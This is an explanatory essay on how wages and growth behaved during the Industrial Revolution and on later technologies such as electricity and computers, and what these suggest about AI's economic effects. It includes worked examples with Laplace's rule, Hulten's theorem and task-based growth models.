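| 1870 to 1910 | 0.31 |

Early steam engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, which made them expensive to run where coal was not cheap. Engineers did not understand the science well, and the price of steam power fell slowly. High-pressure engines, which suited railways and ships as well as factories, did not become widespread until the second half of the nineteenth century. Steam therefore had its largest effect on productivity almost a hundred years after Watt's patent. Crafts concludes that steam is not a historical case of rapid automation that cut labour's share of income.

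### More people on the same land

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation of wages to this growth, through the mechanism Malthus described, in which extra workers on the same land push wages down. They reject the common view that wages stagnated because capital took most of the gains. Their estimates imply that before industrialisation a 10 percent larger population lowered wages by about 7 percent, other things being equal.

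Coal gradually weakened the downward pressure of population growth on wages. Before steam, most energy came from firewood, draught animals and people, and it took land to grow the wood, fodder and grain. Coal supplied about half the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92 percent in 1850, by which time total energy use had grown more than tenfold. By 1860, a 10 percent increase in population lowered wages by only 4 or 5 percent, so productivity growth could finally raise pay even though the population was still growing fast.

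Crafts makes a similar point about the earlier years. He calculates that in the pre-industrial economy, population growth as fast as Britain's would have left real wages about a quarter lower by 1820 than if the population had grown only as fast as that economy could support. Instead wages rose slightly, which he considers a good result. Allen partly agrees, since wages hardly lag behind output when he removes population growth from his model. But he points out that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation.

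The size of the population effect is open to doubt. Bouscasse and his co-authors give land a weight of 0.54 in pre-industrial production, so 10 percent more land would have raised output by about 5 percent. Yet landowners received only about 22 percent of national income in 1770. They note that rents can understate the importance of land when labour is a poor substitute for it. That is possible, but it makes the estimate depend on something nobody can observe directly. Their main wage series, for building labourers, also stagnates in the eighteenth century and climbs after 1800, when Allen's wages stand still, so they are partly explaining a different pause from his.

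### Did wages grow faster than Allen thought?

Most wage series for the period are based on day wages. Historians have usually converted these to yearly incomes by assuming that everyone worked 250 days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this assumption by collecting records of 6,800 payments to men hired by the year. Many of these men also received food and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued using the cost of a fixed basket of goods. They found that yearly incomes grew much more in line with output per person than in earlier estimates based on day wages.

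| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780 to 1840 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5 percent | 0.6 percent |

Humphries and Weisdorf think that much of the extra income probably came from longer hours. By comparing yearly pay with day wages, they estimate that the working year grew from under 150 days at times in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. A labourer who goes from 250 days to 300 earns 20 percent more without any rise in daily pay. The estimate assumes that men hired by the day and men hired by the year earned about the same over twelve months, but court records, in which witnesses described what they had been doing at particular times, also point to very long working years. Humphries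 and Weisdorf still find that labour's share fell to its lowest level, below 60 percent, in the early industrial period before recovering to 65 percent, and they keep what they call a more nuanced version of Engels' pause.

Longer working years may also account for part of the productivity growth that workers supposedly missed out on, because Allen and Crafts measure output per worker, not per hour.

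Gregory Clark, the most optimistic of the four, believes that wages grew faster than output per person and that workers were the main winners. He reaches this conclusion partly because he estimates that output per person grew by only 29 percent between 1760 and 1860, whereas Crafts had earlier estimated 73 percent. Allen objects that Clark overestimated national income around 1801 by using rents from new leases, which cost more than old ones when prices are rising, as they were during the Napoleonic Wars. Clark's figures also imply that productivity grew only in textiles, although other historians have found growth in iron, shipping and farming. Allen's objections to the output figures are persuasive, and even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one.

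### The women who spun by hand

All these estimates are averages, and Humphries and Weisdorf's covers only men. Before spinning machines, spinning wool, cotton or flax into yarn by hand was probably the largest source of work in Britain outside farming, and nearly all spinners were women and children. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, that hand-spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the population. Women could spin at home between other jobs, and spinning was often the only paid work available in winter, when farms needed fewer workers.

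Spinning machines, driven first by hand, then by water and steam, raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. They took over cotton spinning first, and wool and flax later. Workers smashed some in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced people.

Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Benjamin Schneider pieced together more than 200 written sources. The most useful was a survey from 1834, when a government commission on poor relief asked parishes across England and Wales what work was available. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied:

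- 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women;
- 19 percent reported seasonal work, and some of these also belong to the first group;
- 14 percent reported no work for women at all.

Schneider also looked at places that the travel writer Arthur Young described around 1770 and that answered a survey in 1834. In Young's time, women spun in more than 40 percent of these places, and only one had little or irregular work for women. By 1834, none reported any spinning, half had little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had only seasonal work for them.

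The new mills could not make up for this. In 1851 textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. That left a group equal to about 7.5 percent of the population needing other work. Some found it, but nobody knows how many.

The survey cannot show that machines caused the whole shortage. Farming was depressed for much of the period after 1815, and parishes writing to a commission on poor relief had reasons to stress how little work they had. But several parishes brought up the loss of spinning without being asked, and other sources from the time also blame the machines. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the first losses to the 1780s, so the damage lasted about fifty years. It probably hit some families much harder than others, depending on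 who lived in the household and what other work was nearby.

### The handloom weavers

Machine spinning at first helped weavers. The mills produced plenty of cheap yarn and needed weavers to turn it into cloth, and until the 1810s nearly all weaving was done on handlooms in homes and small workshops. During this golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly earned up to 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so thousands of people took it up, including former spinners.

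Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, trace what happened next.

| | 1806 | 1820 | 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver's weekly pay (old pence) | 240 | 99 | 75 |
| Cotton factory worker's weekly pay (old pence) | 121 | 124 | – |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | about 240,000 |

Adjusted for prices, weavers' pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of its level in the golden age. According to evidence that weavers and manufacturers gave Parliament, a weaver's weekly earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. Weavers were asking Parliament for help and may have exaggerated, but people with no sympathy for them also described their poverty.

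Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in weavers' pay to the power loom, a weaving machine driven by water or steam. The timing suggests that it was not the only cause, because most of the fall came before the machines could have replaced many weavers. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when 240,000 people still wove by hand, and the early machines were hardly faster than a handloom. The many newcomers who took up weaving during the good years must also have pushed pay down. From the 1820s the power loom was decisive. By the middle of that decade a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a hand weaver, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

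Some handloom weavers stayed in the trade because they hated the idea of factory discipline. Most also had few alternatives, since the cotton mills hired too slowly before the 1820s to absorb them and no other industry was booming in Lancashire, where many of them lived. Handloom weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*. By 1850 only about 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

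The weavers may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He then served on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting across the north, and in 1821 he added a chapter to his main book admitting that his opinion of machinery had changed considerably. No document shows that the weavers were the reason, and he had already heard the theoretical argument for his new view from another economist in 1817 and rejected it.

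Factory workers' pay was steadier than weavers', but it fell by about 10 percent after inflation between 1806 and 1820. They also worked long hours under close supervision and lived in towns that had grown much faster than their sewers, conditions that a wage index does not measure. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

### What ended the slow growth of wages?

Allen attributes the eventual rise in wages to capital accumulation, Bouscasse and colleagues to the declining importance of land, and Crafts to faster productivity growth. Output per worker grew about 0.3 percent a year in 1800–1830 and 0.9 percent in 1830–1860, while growth in wages, adjusted for consumer prices, rose from 0.15 percent a year to 1 percent. Crafts's explanation fits this timing well, and it does not require labour's share of income to have fallen first and recovered later.

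Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise new tasks, meaning kinds of work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines. Employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add to output. Automation can reduce that amount even as it raises average output per worker, because a mill full of power looms produces a great deal but would gain little from another worker. New tasks increase the amount another worker would add. They say these tasks became widespread only after about 1850, when the railway age was well under way. But Crafts cites evidence that lower-middle-class families, a group that grew as new kinds of jobs appeared, rose from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. New tasks may therefore have helped workers earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest.

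They also argue that workers needed power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and the law kept workers from bargaining together for higher pay. Their argument helps explain why Parliament did so little for the weavers, but it is less convincing about when average wages began to rise. Most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and trade unions had no secure legal status until 1871, but wages had been rising for decades by then. Unions and the vote are more likely to have affected hours, safety and the later growth of pay.

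Cheaper food also helped. Britain repealed its tariffs on imported grain in 1846, and American wheat arrived in bulk after 1870. Allen regards this as secondary, because his model produces rising wages without it.

### What survives the dispute

Crafts's figures and Allen's own later ones both show labour's share of income holding roughly steady in the first half of the nineteenth century, so it now looks doubtful that capitalists took nearly all the gains for half a century. The claim that workers prospered from the start is weaker still, because even on Clark's estimate real wages grew by only 0.6 percent a year between 1780 and 1840, compared with 1.6 percent a year between 1860 and 1900 on Allen's figures.

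People arguing about AI tend to pick one of these claims. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, an opinion piece from a pro-technology think tank in Washington, calls the pessimistic version "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". It is right that the averages are contested, but it does not mention the hand-spinners or the handloom weavers, and the evidence about them does not depend on which wage index is best. Even if average pay rose as fast as Clark believes, a woman in a parish that had lost its spinning would still have had no winter wages.

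## How far can past revolutions guide expectations about AI?

History is a fairly good guide to how slowly new technologies spread, but a poor guide to whether AI will make the whole economy grow faster. It is hard to choose what to compare AI with because it fits into at least two reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case.

Past revolutions fall into two classes. The first is general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computers. Electricity and computers changed how people lived and worked, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Davidson points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The second is rare changes in the long-run growth rate itself, and the only clear examples are farming and industry. On the figures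 Davidson uses, growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The the first class suggests that AI will keep growth near 2 percent or raise it slightly, while the second suggests that growth could rise tenfold.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses a model of the economy and climate to compare two scenarios for AI. Without AI, growth in income per person declines to 1.8 percent a year by 2100. If AI resembles earlier computing, growth is about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. These rates are assumptions based on earlier studies. The Industrial Revolution scenario is cautious, since it roughly doubles growth, while the Industrial Revolution itself multiplied growth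 by about ten.

An estimate can depend on which group a case is compared with, which statisticians call the reference class problem. An insurer can class a marathon runner who smokes with runners or with smokers, and get two different life expectancies. An insurer with thousands of customers can wait to see which method predicts better. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when two models disagree about many people, the disagreement can be used to prove at least one of them wrong and improve it. For a single case such as AI, two equally justified estimates can remain in conflict.

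### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson made the best-known attempt to work out what the second class implies. He extended Brad DeLong's estimates of world output back to two million BC and fitted three periods of exponential growth to them.

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Output doubled every | Doublings it produced |
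|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | At least 9.2 by 2000 |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's formula lets modes overlap, and the change from farming to industry was so gradual that industry overtakes farming only in 2020. Farming and industry each grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the mode before. If a fourth mode were faster by a similar factor, the world economy would double every one to two weeks. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the fourth mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075.

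In the May 2000 version, Hanson found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, he had softened this in the abstract to "weakly suggests", which is about as much as two past transitions can support. The model has also overestimated recent growth. When two modes contribute equally, its growth rate is the average of theirs, which gives about 5.5 percent a year around 2020, but actual growth has been roughly 3 percent. DeLong's adjustment for new kinds of goods accounts for only about 0.7 points of the difference.

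### A worked example with Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The extra numbers have the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the record began. Someone who has seen three sunrises in three days would therefore put the chance of a fourth at 4 in 5 rather than 100%.

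To estimate the chance of a new growth regime by 2100, start by counting centuries:

1. From two million BC to 2026 there are 20,020 centuries, with two changes of regime.
2. The chance of a change in the next century is 3 ÷ 20,022, or 0.015 percent.
3. About three-quarters of this century remains, which brings the chance down to 0.01 percent.

Now count doublings of world output instead:

1. Hanson's three modes add up to about 26 doublings by 2000, and growth since then has added one more. That makes 27, again with two changes.
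2. If growth stayed at 3 percent a year, output would double about three more times by 2100.
3. The chance that none of those three doublings brings a change is 26/29 × 27/30 × 28/31, or 73 percent. The chance of at least one change is 27 percent.

The same history has produced two answers that differ by a factor of more than two thousand, and choosing other starting points changes them again. The last row below uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, which Knoema, a data website, summarises as a 348-fold rise in world output over 2,000 years, or 8.4 doublings. Growth since Maddison's series ended brings the total to about nine doublings.

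| Start of the record | Past changes | Chance by 2100, counting centuries | Chance by 2100, counting doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million BC | 2 | 0.01 percent | 27 percent |
| About 4900 BC, after the change to farming | 1 | 2 percent | 26 percent |
| AD 1 | 1 | 7 percent | 42 percent |

Counting half-doublings instead of doublings barely changes the 27 percent. The estimate depends more on whether time or economic activity brings about new regimes. Counting centuries gives a century in which perhaps half a million people hunted and gathered the same weight as one with eight billion people and thousands of laboratories. Counting doublings is more plausible, because a larger economy makes more attempts at finding something new. But if every unit of output counted as one attempt, the probability would be close to 100 percent, since at 3 percent growth the world would produce several times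 more by 2100 than in all of history so far. The number of past changes is also a judgement. Hanson fitted the same data almost as well with four modes, which makes three changes and raises the estimate from 27 to 35 percent.

Laplace's rule therefore can't provide a forecast here. It can show that the rarity of past changes, measured in years, is a weak argument against another one, but it gives no better support to the claim that a new regime is due.

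Tom Davidson tried to repair Laplace's rule in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. The report estimates when AI will match people at virtually any mental task, not when growth will change, but it faces the same difficulty. The rule gives even odds of success on the first trial, before there is any evidence. Applied to AI research, it implies a 91 percent chance of success within the first ten years if each year is a trial, and 99 percent if each month is. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* similarly argues that the rule does worst when success is likely to take long and the record is short.

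To fix this, Davidson sets the chance of success on the first trial using common sense and several reference classes. If that chance is 1 in N, and each failure counts as it does in Laplace's rule, the chance after n failures is 1 ÷ (N + n). Davidson favoured 1 in 300 for a year of AI research, which gives an estimate of 4 percent for 2036, compared with 20 percent under Laplace's rule. The result still depends on what counts as a trial. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, the central figure rises to 8 percent if a trial is a year of one researcher's work and to 15 percent if it is an increase in computing power. Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems already are, so the figures are now of interest mainly for the method.

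The same fix makes the estimates in the growth example more consistent. Suppose that, before looking at history, we give each doubling a 1 in 20 chance of bringing a new regime. The three estimates in the right-hand column become 18, 15 and 19 percent. They agree better because they now depend heavily on the assumed 1 in 20, and an assumption of 1 in 200 would give far lower numbers.

### Has growth been accelerating all along?

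Hanson's steps are one way to read the long record. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 for a smoother pattern, in which more people have more ideas, better ideas feed more people, and growth speeds up continuously. In symbols,

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is the size of the population or economy and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth rises with size and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Kremer found a B of about 1 for population. David Roodman, who extended this work in a post for Open Philanthropy, put it at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, which means that growth rises tenfold whenever output rises 66-fold.

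Such curves have a poor record of prediction near the point where they reach infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047, which would require economic growth of about 9 percent a year by now, three times the actual rate.

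Davidson attributes the shortfall to falling birth rates. From about 1880, parents in the leading economies had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people who could have ideas. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. AI systems that could do research might take the place of the missing people, so that more output would again lead to more ideas. The past acceleration, if it happened, is therefore relevant to AI.

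In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that growth accelerated continuously before the Industrial Revolution. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Better archaeological data, though still weak, did not clearly show continuous acceleration either. A single jump in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

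The output figures are even less reliable. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), DeLong describes making up data on early incomes "out of thin air" by inferring them from population growth. Maddison's figures are hardly an independent check. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for a book on the long-term future, notes that Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 population atlas for everything before 1500, and DeLong's figures rest partly on the same atlas. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* still relies on Maddison for the years before 1820.

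The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this criticism in reply to Garfinkel. An error of 50 percent in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to change whether growth appears to speed up afterwards. But Christiano argued that continuous acceleration is still the simpler theory, and that three separate exponentials are a terrible fit to the better data from after 1500. Roodman concedes that growth may have risen in bursts, because his model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gives only about a one in ten chance of the economy being as large as it was in 1820.

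Garfinkel is right about the ancient data, and without them the evidence for accelerating growth comes mostly from one episode. That weakens any attempt to predict when growth will next accelerate by extrapolating from the past, but it doesn't rule out another acceleration. As Holden Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, if industry was a new mode of growth, a faster one could follow.

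### Why electricity and computers took so long

General-purpose technologies have far better records, which show long delays. The economic historian Paul David described one such delay, in American factories, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power in 1900 and reached half only around 1920.

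In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to the power they needed. Many of the first factories to electrify only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved a little fuel, and kept the shafts and belts.

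The large gains came from putting a small electric motor on each machine. Factories could then spread out on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the rest. That required new buildings, and engineers and managers who knew how to design and run them. Owners of old mills that were still in good condition had little reason to tear them down, and electricity was expensive until large power stations became common. David estimated that the adoption of these motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s, although this is a rough estimate based on differences between industries.

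Computers followed a similar course. American customers could buy one from 1951, Intel sold the first microprocessor (a processor on a single chip) in 1971, and IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2003) studied 527 large American firms and found one reason for the delay. The productivity gains from computers were up to five times larger over five to seven years than over one year. Firms first had to retrain people, change who made decisions and redesign how they worked.

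| Technology | Starting date | Clear effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1769, Watt's patent | 1850s and 1860s | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity | 1882, Edison's New York station | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | 1951, commercial sale | Mid-1990s | About 45 years |
| Computers | 1971, microprocessor | Mid-1990s | About 25 years |

Whether the delays are shrinking depends on which row is used for computers. Wider evidence suggests that technologies now reach countries sooner after they are invented. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that the delay was about four years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. But Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries were catching up in how soon they first got a technology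 while falling further behind in how much they used it. The evidence that technologies arrive sooner is therefore clearer than the evidence that they come into thorough use sooner, and productivity depends on thorough use.

The starting date for AI is just as debatable. Counting 25 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2047, but AI research began in the 1950s, and measured from then, the delay is already longer than electricity's.

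### The technologies nobody lists

A list of past revolutions includes only the technologies that succeeded. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free, and in the 1960s airlines ordered supersonic jets that they expected to replace ordinary ones. Steam and electricity are on the list, but these two are not. If three promising technologies out of three transformed the economy, Laplace's rule gives the next one an 80 percent chance. If the true record is three out of thirty, the chance is 12.5 percent. Nobody has a complete list of the failures. Davidson's list of 11 research efforts, which took a median of 75 years, also included only successes, so Davidson lowered one estimate to allow for the missing failures.

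AI has already avoided some of the problems that made other technologies fail, since it works and people use it widely. That makes failure less likely but is little evidence about whether AI will change the growth rate. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar (2005) listed 24 general-purpose technologies since farming began, including writing, iron, printing and the railway. The world's long-run growth rate has clearly shifted only twice in that time. Their list also included nanotechnology, which still hasn't transformed anything.

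### Is AI different?

Some differences from the past are unrelated to technology. The journalist Sarah O'Connor argues in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* that Britain's institutions were so different then that there is little reason to expect wages to follow the same course now. Claims about AI itself matter more for growth, because they are reasons to move AI from the first reference class to the second.

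AI spreads through phones, computers and networks that people already have, which is the easiest difference from past revolutions to confirm. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, note that ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its launch, whereas steam and electricity took decades to spread. AI thus avoids the delay electricity faced while power stations were built and wires laid, although AI companies still have to build data centres. Organisations also still have to redesign how they work, as factories did for electricity. A hospital can buy an AI system in a day but may need years to settle who checks its diagnoses and who is liable for mistakes. AI agents may shorten this stage because, unlike electric motors, they can use existing software and help with the redesign.

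A more important claim is that AI could replace human labour in general. The power loom replaced weavers but could not keep accounts or drive a cart, so other work remained for people. Robots are not yet capable enough to replace people this broadly, but if AI and robots could do nearly all work, companies could expand the workforce by building more machines, and economic growth would no longer depend on how many children people have. No earlier general-purpose technology did this, so the steady 2 percent growth of the past 150 years would then be a poor guide to the future.

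AI may also speed up invention itself. *Closer to Language than Steam* compares it with writing and printing, which also helped people build on one another's ideas. Computers did too, but growth in the leading economies did not rise for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the scale will be different with AI, because human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year while the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster. Davidson notes, however, that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while income per person has grown at a constant rate, probably because new ideas are becoming harder to find. AI's recent results in mathematics are strong evidence that it can find new ideas without much human help. But mathematics needs no laboratory, whereas a drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs years of trials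 in patients.

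## How could AI speed up economic growth, and what would limit it?

AI can lower the cost of work that people already do, and it can speed up the research that produces new technology. Cheaper work raises output to a higher level, but growth returns to normal once the change is complete. For growth to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one easier, and automating research alone may not be enough.

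### Doing existing work more cheaply

If a family spends 10 percent of its budget on clothes and clothes become 20 percent cheaper, the family saves 2 percent of its budget. Hulten's theorem applies the same calculation to a whole economy. The gain in total factor productivity is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there.

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who co-wrote the study of the handloom weavers, used this sum to estimate what AI would do for the United States over ten years. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, took his inputs from other people's studies:

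1. AI could affect about 20 percent of work tasks, weighted by the wages paid for them.
2. Using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task, the average from two experiments. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the total saving is 14.4 percent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent.

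Total factor productivity would therefore be 0.66 percent higher after ten years. Allowing for some extra investment, Acemoglu expects GDP to be 0.93 to 1.16 percent higher. With American GDP per person at $75,000, that is an extra $700 to $870 per person a year.

He thinks even this estimate may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where it is clear what a good result looks like. He guesses that at most 73 percent of the affected tasks are like this and that the gains on the rest will be a quarter as large, which lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent.

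The method is sound for small changes, but the second input, 23 percent, looks too low. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system. A company can rent a language model by the month without that cost. If AI were profitable for all the affected tasks, the same calculation would give 2.9 percent. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's method but counts a wider range of occupations.

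Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on science, because he thought large scientific advances were unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest problem with his paper. It argues that productivity growth could double just because more fields of research started to rely on heavy computing. Mathematical results don't raise GDP by themselves, but AI's recent ones make Acemoglu's reason for the omission look weaker than it did in 2024.

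### What happens if half of all tasks become free?

Multiplying a share by a saving stops working when the savings are very large. If half of all tasks became free, it would give a gain of 50 percent, which is much too low. A better tool is a model in which the economy needs many different tasks and can only partly replace one with another. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use this version:

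Y = (Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and ωᵢ is that task's share of spending at the start. Korinek and colleagues set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5, which means that one task cannot easily replace another. The formula then becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 ÷ Σ(ωᵢ² ÷ yᵢ)

We can divide all tasks into two groups, each with half of all spending and half of all workers, and set the total workforce to 1.

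1. At the start, each group contributes 0.5² ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum. Output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.
2. AI makes the first group free, so the economy can have as much of it as it likes and its term falls to zero. If workers in the second group carry on as before and nobody joins them, output is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.
3. If everyone from the first group moves to the second, twice as much of that work gets done. Its term becomes 0.5² ÷ 1 = 0.25, and output is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

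Output doubles, then quadruples, but it does not become infinite, because the second group of tasks still takes people's time. Similarly, if a journey takes an hour by train and an hour by ferry, making the train instant cuts the total from two hours to one. If the railway's staff and money then go into making the ferry twice as fast, the journey takes half an hour, and no improvement to the train can shorten it further.

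| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75 percent | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times |

In the last column, output quadruples every time the share of tasks left for people halves. If that share halved every five years, output would grow by 32 percent a year, which counts as explosive growth. If it halved every 35 years, output would grow by about 4 percent a year. Explosive growth therefore requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks very quickly, though it does not have to take over all of them.

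The result depends heavily on the elasticity, σ, and the evidence for its value is thin. If AI does half of all tasks for free and everyone moves to the other half, output rises 2.5 times when σ is 0.25 and 16 times when it is 0.75. When σ is 1 or more, output has no limit. The value of 0.5 comes from a single estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and Korinek and colleagues note that other estimates fall on both sides of 1. The example also overstates AI's effect by treating its work as free, when it needs chips and electricity.

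The model can be used to check other estimates. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford academic argues that AI could at best double productivity in manufacturing and professions such as law and banking. Because these make up about 20 percent of the British and American economies, he concludes that total output would rise by only 20 percent. With σ at 0.5, the model gives a smaller gain of 11 to 13 percent, because people do not want twice as many contracts. The weaker part of his argument is the assumption that AI would affect only 20 percent of the economy, since construction companies and care homes also employ managers, accountants and schedulers. Korinek and colleagues count 62 percent of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

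### Why more research may not mean faster growth for long

New ideas raise output too, whether they are vaccines or better ways to run a warehouse. Economists often describe their growth with this equation:

growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ ÷ A^β

- A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes a worker.
- R is the amount of research, including people, equipment and computing.
- λ allows for duplicated effort. If it is below 1, doubling the research less than doubles the number of new ideas.
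- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. Many papers write it as 1 − φ.
- ν is a constant that converts research into growth.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured how fast the search for new ideas gets harder. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers by then as in the early 1970s. Korinek and colleagues use the paper's economy-wide estimate and set λ at 1 and β at 2.86. At those values, each time the stock of ideas doubles, the research needed to keep it growing at the same rate rises by a factor of 2^2.86, or about seven.

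Steady growth therefore needs ever more research. For ideas to grow by 1.67 percent a year, research has to grow by 2.86 × 1.67, or 4.8 percent a year, much faster than GDP. The United States has managed this by spending a rising share of its income on research. Korinek and colleagues assume a trend in which the share rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030. The share can't rise for ever, so some of AI's contribution may go towards keeping growth from slowing.

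Suppose AI increased the amount of research tenfold overnight, and research then grew at its usual pace. The stock of ideas would at first grow ten times faster than before, at 16.7 percent a year. As the easier discoveries ran out, its growth would slow to the old rate, leaving the stock about 2.2 times larger than it would otherwise have been. Medicine and engineering would benefit greatly for a few decades, but growth would not be explosive.

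### When would automated research make growth explode?

Growth keeps accelerating only if new ideas increase the amount of research by enough to outrun the rising difficulty. Suppose research grows in proportion to A^k. With λ equal to 1, the equation becomes

growth rate of ideas = ν × A^(k − β)

If k is greater than β, each new idea makes the next one come sooner, which produces the same kind of curve that Michael Kremer fitted to world population. If k is smaller than β, each round of feedback is weaker than the one before.

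The value of k depends on how much work machines can do besides research. If AI did all research, people still did much of the other work, and society spent a fixed share of its income on research, then doubling the stock of ideas would eventually double income per person, and with it the research budget. In that case k would be 1, far below 2.86. If machines also did most of the work of producing goods, higher output would pay for more machines, which would raise output further, and k could be much larger.

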